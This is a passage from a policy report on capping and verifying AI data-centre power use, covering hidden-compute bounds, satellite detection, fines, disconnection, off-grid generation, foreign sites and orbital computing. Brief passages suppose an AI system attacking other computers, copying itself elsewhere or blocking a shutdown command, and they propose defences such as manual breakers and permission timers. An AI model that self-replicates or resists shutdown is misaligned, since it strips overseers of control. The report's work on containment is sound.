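maximum hidden work = (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ minimum energy per hidden operation

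Overhead here is the power a chip uses even when it is not calculating. Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Under both constraints, the researchers found that hidden work could in the worst case equal 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip runs faster in some formats than in others.

This worst case assumes that every uncertainty works against the inspectors at once, which may not be physically possible. But in an experiment, the chip did undeclared work equal to 41% of its capacity while its total energy still looked normal. The declared work took up only about 22% of capacity, so the chip did nearly three times as much work as declared. Together, the experiment and the worst case put the true limit for this chip between 0.41 and 1.16.

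Inspectors could narrow the range by repeating the declared work on their own chips to see how much energy it should use. The worst case would then fall to 0.34, but only if they also knew the clock speed of the operator's chips, which there is no practical way to verify yet. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the worst case to 0.059 by also assuming that any hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads they measured, and that the chip's overhead is the same as that of a chip already in use.

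All these figures are for one type of chip, and nobody has worked out the equivalent for a whole facility. A power cap can still set a maximum for total computing, but it remains uncertain how much computing happened below that maximum.

### Searching for undeclared sites

These meters are useful only at data centres that inspectors know about. Epoch AI finds large sites partly by looking for buildings with outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. A government with intelligence agencies and legal powers could probably find more.

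Detection gets much harder as sites get smaller, for reasons shown in the table. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical lower limit for detecting data centres in satellite images at about 10 MW. It cites a test in which an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

| Size of site | Cooling equipment visible from above | Other customers with similarly steady electricity use |
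|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Many mid-sized businesses |

A 10 MW site is now large enough to matter. If it used Rubin chips as efficiently as NVIDIA's design does, it could do 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days with 8-bit numbers, about half the compute used to train Grok 4. As chips improve, more computing will fit into sites that are hard to identify by satellite.

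Satellite images are most useful during construction, when a site changes visibly from month to month. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. The developer said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but the images suggested they were still nearing completion in August. A finished site changes much less, and cars in the car park show only that people are probably working there. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

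Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for sites whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because their chips and cooling run constantly. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when sites start operating. But a megawatt of AI training gives off the same heat as a megawatt of video streaming, so infrared images cannot distinguish between them.

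Heat is also hard to detect through water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that thermal detection would probably work only in very shallow or calm water. Satellites would have a better chance of spotting an underwater data centre during construction, and maintenance visits might also reveal it.

If utilities cooperate, electricity records can reveal large, steady loads that do not match a building's stated use. The records alone cannot identify AI, because cryptocurrency mining can produce a very similar pattern of electricity use. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Utility records also miss any site that generates all its own power.

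Combining sources catches more sites than relying on one. If satellite images and electricity records each missed one site in five, and their failures were independent, only one site in 25 would escape both. Chip sales provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That sets a rough but very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

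### Which limits governments could verify now

A cap on the facility power of declared sites is the easiest limit to verify. The meters already exist, their error is small, and inspectors don't need to know anything about the models. A cap on IT power would also be practical, but it would require more meters and regular access to the building.

Governments could also verify a ban on building large data centres, since construction is visible and needs permits. They could not tell from outside whether an operator was replacing the chips in an existing building, so a ban that covered upgrades would require inspections. They could verify a national power cap for the sites on the register, but with growing uncertainty for sites below about 10 MW. A company cap is harder to verify from outside, because Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site even when it has a good estimate of the site's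 size.

Power readings cannot yet verify a cap on training or research compute, or a rule that allows inference but forbids training. The best results come from single chips and simulations, so the obvious next step is to test the methods at a working data centre. Baker and colleagues treat power sensors as one of six layers of verification. The others are security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but the technical ones still have unsolved problems.

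A government that wanted to act now could therefore cap facility power and require meters that take at least two readings a second. It could enforce the cap with 15-minute averages and keep the faster readings sealed on site, to be used for workload checks if such checks prove reliable.

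## Enforcing the limit on running, off-grid and foreign facilities

If the meters show that a site has gone over its cap, the regulator can fine the operator, stop the site from expanding, order it to use less power or disconnect it. These measures work best on a site that is in the regulator's own country and takes its power from the public grid. But developers are planning many sites that generate their own power, and they could also build abroad or, eventually, in orbit.

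### From fines to disconnection

A fine deters an operator only if it exceeds the value of the extra computing. At the prices used earlier, one megawatt of capacity needs about $15 million of GB200 racks and $9 million of construction. If the chips last five years and the building 15, that comes to $3.6 million a year, or about $410 per megawatt-hour. The operator presumably expects to earn more than this, so a fine of $100 per MWh would be little more than a surcharge on its electricity. At $2,000 per MWh, an operator that ran 10 MW over its cap for 100 days would owe $48 million.

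Penalties under existing laws can be far too small to deter violations. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, is suing xAI, now part of SpaceX, over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power the Colossus 2 data centre. It seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). A full year of violations would come to about $45 million, or 0.2% of the roughly $23 billion it would cost to build a site of that size and fill it with GB200 racks.

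A regulator can also take back the benefit of cheating. In the European Union's carbon market, a company that emits more than its allowances cover pays a fine and still has to hand in the missing allowances. Similarly, a site that exceeded its cap by 10 MW for 100 days could have to stay 20 MW below it for the next 100. A developer racing to finish a model first might accept that penalty, so deliberate violations would need a stronger one.

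Refusing permission to expand would hurt fast-growing companies most, and it would not interrupt anyone's service. It would have little effect on a company that already had enough capacity to train the model it wanted. To stop a violation in progress, the regulator would have to order the operator to cut its power use by a set number of megawatts by a deadline, and disconnect the site if the operator refused. In an emergency, the regulator would need the authority to disconnect the site without taking the earlier steps.

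### How a site reduces its load

The quickest method is to lower the chips' power limit, which takes effect within seconds and lets jobs continue more slowly. Operators can pause jobs or give them fewer chips. A training program first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its progress, so that it can resume later. Operators can also send work to another site.

A data centre still uses a lot of power when every job is paused. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts idle power at 20–25% of full power, so a 100 MW site would still draw 20–25 MW. To go lower, staff would have to switch servers off. Answering users is harder to postpone than training, because most requests cannot wait. To save power, the site has to turn some requests away, answer more slowly or pass them to another data centre.

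Cooling has to keep running after the computing stops. If the pumps stopped while a 1,000-watt chip was working, a cold plate made of half a kilogram of copper and holding 100 grams of water would warm by about 1.6 °C a second, or 30 °C in under 20 seconds. Chips slow down and then switch off when they overheat, so the likely result is a crash, lost work and perhaps some damaged hardware.

In an orderly shutdown, staff save the work, stop the jobs and switch off the servers. They stop the pumps last, after the coolant has carried away the heat left in the metal. A regulator should therefore never force a shutdown by cutting the cooling, and the pumps and their controls need a separate electrical supply that stays on when the breakers to the computers open.

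If officials fear that an AI system is attacking other computers or copying itself elsewhere, they face a difficult choice between cutting the power immediately and taking time to save a checkpoint. Investigators may later need the model and its records. Cutting the site's outside network links first would give staff a chance to preserve this evidence before they cut the power.

### Trials of flexible data centres

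Emerald AI, which sells software for managing data-centre power, has tested these methods with utilities and chip companies. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix, Arizona. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in London and an experiment that moved work from Virginia to Illinois.

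| Trial | Equipment | Reduction | Duration | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 A100 chips, about 0.1 MW at full power | 25% | 3 hours | Flexible jobs slowed or paused within agreed limits |
| London, December 2025 | 96 Blackwell Ultra chips, 0.13 MW | 30% in about 40 seconds; 10–40% in longer tests | 2–10 hours in longer tests | Top-priority jobs kept nearly full speed; others slowed or waited |
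| Virginia to Illinois | 80 H100 chips at each site, 0.06 MW per site | Chips in Virginia held to 375 watts | 3 hours | Answers from Virginia began about 30 milliseconds later |

In Phoenix, the researchers sorted jobs by how much delay their users would accept. Jobs in the strictest group could not be slowed at all, while those in the most flexible group could be slowed by up to half over three to six hours. The software then chose which jobs to slow or pause. It met the power target within these limits in all 33 experiments, although the researchers had measured each job's behaviour beforehand.

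The London test was harder because the software had no information about when jobs would start or finish, and some orders came without warning. The software met more than 200 power targets over five days. In one test, it cut power by 40% in about a minute.

These are good results on real hardware, but the London cluster was about one eight-thousandth the size of New Carlisle. Its jobs were training, fine-tuning and large batches of inference, which are easier to delay than live conversations with customers. Emerald AI's staff led the work, and the company's investors include NVIDIA and National Grid's investment arm. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes the London trial as the blueprint for the next step, Aurora, a much larger site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia.

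The trials also did not test a lasting cap. In the longer London tests, the software moved flexible jobs to off-peak hours. Under a permanent cut there would be no such hours, and the least urgent jobs would never run. In the Virginia experiment, the Illinois site picked up work as the Virginia site slowed down, and used 3.1 kW more. Shifting work this way helps a strained local grid, but if the operator could do it on a large scale, a cap on one site would lose much of its effect.

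### Orders to cut power in Texas and Quebec

Texas already makes large data centres accept forced power cuts. Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* explains that Senate Bill 6 covers non-critical customers that connect to the transmission grid after 2025. When the grid operator has to cut off customers to prevent a wider blackout, these sites must take their share of the cuts. Utility Dive reports that a separate voluntary programme lets loads of 75 MW or more either reduce demand or switch to backup generators. Switching to generators helps the grid but may not reduce computing.

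In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas applied the law to a planned 260 MW AI data centre that will share a grid connection with a wind farm. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the site must be able to cut its consumption to zero within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. The grid operator must give an hour's notice when practicable. The conditions also bind any future owner.

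The developers objected that a neighbouring data centre behind the same connection already had to cut 265.5 MW, the wind farm's full capacity. The commission replied that if only one site shut down, the other could use the wind power. One developer, Crusoe, also argued that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and cause data loss. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that companies accept in exchange for a faster connection.

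An AI regulator could borrow this approach by making it a condition of grid connection that a data centre can shut down, before the owner has anything to lose. The Texas order applies only to grid emergencies, and it requires the site to disconnect from the public grid, not to stop its computers. The wider site will also have 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines.

Quebec's rule is closer to a limit on a particular kind of computing. Hydro-Québec's tariff for cryptocurrency miners lets it order a customer to cut demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A 100 MW AI site on the same terms would have to drop to 5 MW, well below its idle level, so it would have to turn off most of its servers. The tariff would give a government a tested way to interrupt computing, but it would hardly slow AI, because 300 hours is only 3.4% of a year.

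Hydro-Québec's penalties may be more useful for a lasting cap. The utility charges a higher price for electricity that cryptocurrency miners use above their limit or without authorisation. A customer that declares a different use can also face different connection costs if the utility discovers the mining within five years. An AI rule could treat undeclared training in the same way, although telling training from inference is much harder than identifying a mining machine.

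### Preventing abuse and protecting essential services

A government could abuse the power to switch off data centres by using it against a company that hosts its critics, or against a rival of a firm it favours. The law should therefore define what counts as an emergency, require a second agency to approve any shutdown order, and make the order expire within days unless a court extends it. The operator should be compensated if the order had no reasonable basis.

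When there is immediate danger, American law allows the government to act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down dangerous mines at once, partly because the owners could get a prompt review. A similar procedure could work for data centres if judges had access to technical advice and secret evidence.

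The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) has some of the right safeguards. During a heat wave in July 2026, it let PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, make large customers use their backup generators as a last resort. The order lasted four days, required PJM to report any use of it within one day, and exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment and defence sites, among others.

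That list would not be enough for an AI shutdown, because essential services can share a building with a training run. Operators would need to put essential services on separate circuits and test regularly to show that they keep working when the rest of the site loses power. A service that could not tolerate an interruption should also have a second site ready to take over.

Operators would have an incentive to claim that as much of their work as possible is essential. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that when xAI asked an appeals court to pause the turbine case, it said the American military relies on its Grok model for targeting. ChatAI's *Justice Department Sides With xAI in Fight Over Data Center Pollution Claims* (2026) reports that the Justice Department also argued that shutting off the company's power could harm national security. Such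 claims may be true, which is a good reason to make companies separate essential services from their other work before a crisis.

The shutdown equipment needs protection. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controls of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. If officials could switch off a data centre over the internet, hackers might be able to do so too, or an AI system might block the command. Breakers that trained staff open by hand are slower, but much harder to attack remotely.

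Grid operators also need some warning before a regulator cuts off large sites. On 22 July 2026, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres to disconnect suddenly. PJM reports that about 3,800 MW of load disconnected in two waves, the second partly because the first had raised the voltage. Operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no serious damage. A regulator cutting off several large sites should do so in stages unless the danger is extreme.

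### Why cutting the grid supply may not stop a site

The data centres that left the Virginia grid that morning switched to their own backup power. If a regulator opened the grid breaker at such a site, batteries would likewise carry the load for a few minutes while the diesel generators started, and the computers might not pause. To stop the site, staff would also have to lock out the generators and batteries, or open the breakers between them and the computers.

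A site that runs on diesel generators needs regular fuel deliveries. A generator burns about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site would need about 650,000 litres a day, or more than 20 large tanker loads. Officials could stop the deliveries, but a site with two days of fuel could do a lot of damage before the tanks were empty.

Gas plants that supply a site permanently are a bigger problem, and developers want many more of them. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March, data centres worldwide had 2,000 MW of on-site gas generation operating and about 114,000 MW planned. Almost 90% of the projects were in the United States. By August, Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, counted 189,000 MW of American gas power in development for data centres, including dedicated plants located off-site.

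Only 16,900 MW of that was under construction. More than half of the planned projects tied to data centres worldwide had not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter had no start date. Many will never be built, but the capacity under construction equals more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, so a cap that ignored private power would soon miss a large share of AI data-centre capacity.

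The biggest companies are turning to on-site power. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed deals for more than 5,000 MW of on-site capacity in 2026. Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas, and plans 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so a rule written only for turbines would not cover them.

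### Reaching private power

A cap on facility power already covers on-site generation in principle. A government could enforce it through the permits, fuel and equipment that a private power plant needs.

**Permits.** A plant's air-pollution permit should include the site's limit in megawatts. If the permit limited only pollution, the plant could install better filters and produce more electricity with the same emissions.

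The Southaven case shows how slowly enforcement through permits can work. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that temporary turbines are not exempt from air permits (TechSpot, *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*). Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, published by lawyers for the NAACP, cites thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines running nearly two weeks later.

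*xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that Mississippi issued an air permit for on-site power at the data centre in March. The NAACP sued in April, alleging that 27 turbines were operating without a permit. On 30 October the judge refused to dismiss the case and confirmed the NAACP's right to sue, according to *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026). She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. An AI developer could complete several training runs in the time this has taken, so a cap would need an agency that can order generators to stop while the courts consider a case.

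**Fuel.** More than 80% of the on-site generation that developers have announced would use natural gas, according to S&P Global. A plant that supplies a large site usually needs a pipeline because it burns so much gas. Pipeline companies know how much gas each large customer takes, and the law could require them to report it and to reduce deliveries on the regulator's orders. Stored liquefied gas could keep a site going for a while, but the tanks and lorries would be easy to see.

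**Equipment.** Three companies lead the market for large gas turbines, and their customers already wait years for delivery. A government could require these companies to report sales to data centres and to sell only to sites with room under their caps. These rules would work less well for engines, which are smaller and quicker to make. Martos found that the engine capacity planned for data centres more than tripled in six months to 45,000 MW, because developers wanted to avoid the wait for turbines.

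Solar power would need no fuel and would avoid most air permits. To average 100 MW, a site might need 400 MW of panels, roughly eight square kilometres of land and enough batteries to last through the night. An installation that size would be visible to satellites, but the regulator would still need a meter at the site and the authority to disconnect it. Nuclear plants need a licence and take years to build, so they would be easier to bring under the limit from the start.

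### Moving computing abroad

A company can copy a model to another country much faster than it can move a data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The company could continue training the same day if it already had chips abroad, but the move could take a year or two if it had to build a new site.

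A national cap could reduce computing at home much more than worldwide. Suppose a cap in the United States prevented 5,000 MW of new domestic capacity, and companies built 4,000 MW abroad instead. Global capacity would be only 1,000 MW lower, and the American government would have less control over the 4,000 MW that moved.

Several countries could take some of that capacity. France exported about 89 TWh more electricity than it imported in 2024, an average of around 10,000 MW. The plants already exist, but France's neighbours use that power, so a large data-centre industry there would raise their prices. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and gas, and in 2025 it announced a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. China added more than 400,000 MW of generating capacity in 2024. Most of this was solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their full capacity,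 but the addition is still very large compared with the 30,000 MW of AI data centres in the world a year later.

A country with spare electricity over a year may still lack spare power on the hottest afternoon, or a strong enough grid where a developer wants to build. If it has gas, it could let the developer build its own power plant, as American states do. The shortage of gas turbines would slow this everywhere.

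Export rules for chips give the United States more influence over foreign sites than electricity controls could. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and American law can cover chips made in Taiwan because the factories use American technology. An export licence could require the buyer to register the site, install power meters and accept a cap on power use. These conditions would be milder than the export ban in the Sanders bill, and allies would be more likely to cooperate.

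Chip rules also do little about chips already abroad, smuggled chips or the chips that China makes itself. A tighter American rule might help Chinese chip makers win customers in third countries.

A developer in California could also avoid the limit by renting computers in Malaysia to train a model, without exporting any chips. Congress could close part of this gap by counting the power that American companies use abroad, at sites they own or rent, towards their domestic limits. It could enforce that rule against the companies' offices and bank accounts in the United States, but it could not enforce it against a foreign competitor with no American business.

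### What an international agreement would have to cover

An agreement between the United States and China would cover many of today's most important developers, but companies could still build elsewhere. The countries that host large data centres or make essential chip equipment, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would also have to take part. Including the Gulf states early would help, because they would have more to lose by joining later.

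The agreement would need a single definition of facility power that includes both grid electricity and private generation. It would also have to say which country is responsible when an American company rents a site in the Emirates that runs on Emirati gas. The simplest rule would make the host country responsible for metering the site and the company's home country responsible for the company's total power use, which would give both countries a reason to check the figures.

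Dividing the total among countries would be the hardest part. If governments shared 30,000 MW by population, the United States would get about 1,250 MW, only slightly more than the New Carlisle site uses for its computers. Sharing it according to existing capacity would suit the United States but keep poorer countries out of the industry. A compromise might let countries with few data centres add capacity for some years while the leaders held theirs level or reduced it. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries extra time to phase out the chemicals it covers.

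That treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that refused to join. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips, turbines or maintenance to non-members, or to members that broke the limit. They would need such measures because no international body could cut the power to a data centre in another country. Chips fail and become outdated within a few years, so stopping deliveries would weaken a country's AI capacity over time, but it would not end a training run already under way.

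In an emergency, governments would need a faster procedure, which could include a hotline, a named authority in each country with the power to shut down a site, and a deadline of perhaps an hour for a response. Regular drills would show whether the procedure worked. A government might well refuse to switch off its own leading laboratory at a rival's request, so the agreement should state what evidence would justify a request.

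### Data centres in orbit

Solar-powered satellites could do computing without a grid connection. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025. Google plans to launch two test satellites with the satellite company Planet in early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 to approve up to a million data-centre satellites. In late 2026, orbital computing is still insignificant next to sites of hundreds of megawatts on the ground.

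Cooling is a serious obstacle. Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The power that a surface radiates is:

power per square metre = emissivity × σ × T⁴

Emissivity measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. T is the surface's temperature in kelvins, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, the surface radiates about 413 watts per square metre. Releasing 1 MW therefore takes about 2,400 square metres of radiating surface. A flat panel that radiates from both sides could be half that size.

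Sunlight makes this worse, because it delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere. A surface that faced the sun and absorbed 20% of the light would take in 272 watts per square metre, leaving only 141 for cooling, so 1 MW would need about 7,100 square metres. Designers can avoid most of this by keeping the panels edge-on to the sun, although the Earth also radiates some heat towards them. Raising the radiator temperature to 320 K, close to the coolant temperature that NVIDIA's Rubin servers accept, also reduces the area needed for 1 MW, to about 1,900 square metres.

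The satellite also needs solar panels, about 2,450 square metres per MW in full sunlight at 30% efficiency. A project with 41 MW, enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days on the most favourable Rubin figures, would need about 100,000 square metres of solar panels and the same area of radiator surface at 300 K. If the radiators were two-sided and weighed 5 kg per square metre, they alone would weigh about 250 tonnes. Engineers could split this among many satellites, but these would need very fast links to train one model together. Answering users' questions would be easier, because each satellite could work mostly on its own.

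Data centres in orbit would be off the grid but still subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A government could count a satellite's solar power towards its owner's power limit. It could check the total before launch, while inspectors can still reach the hardware, and refuse a launch or radio licence to an operator that was over the limit.

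Shutting down a satellite in an emergency would be harder, because nobody could cut its power by hand. The regulator could order the operator to send a shutdown command and could close the ground stations that carry the satellite's data. If the operator had lost control, the satellite might keep computing and might still reach the ground through stations in another country. A licence could require a separate shutdown receiver that the satellite's main computers cannot change, and a timer that switches the chips off unless it regularly receives permission to continue.
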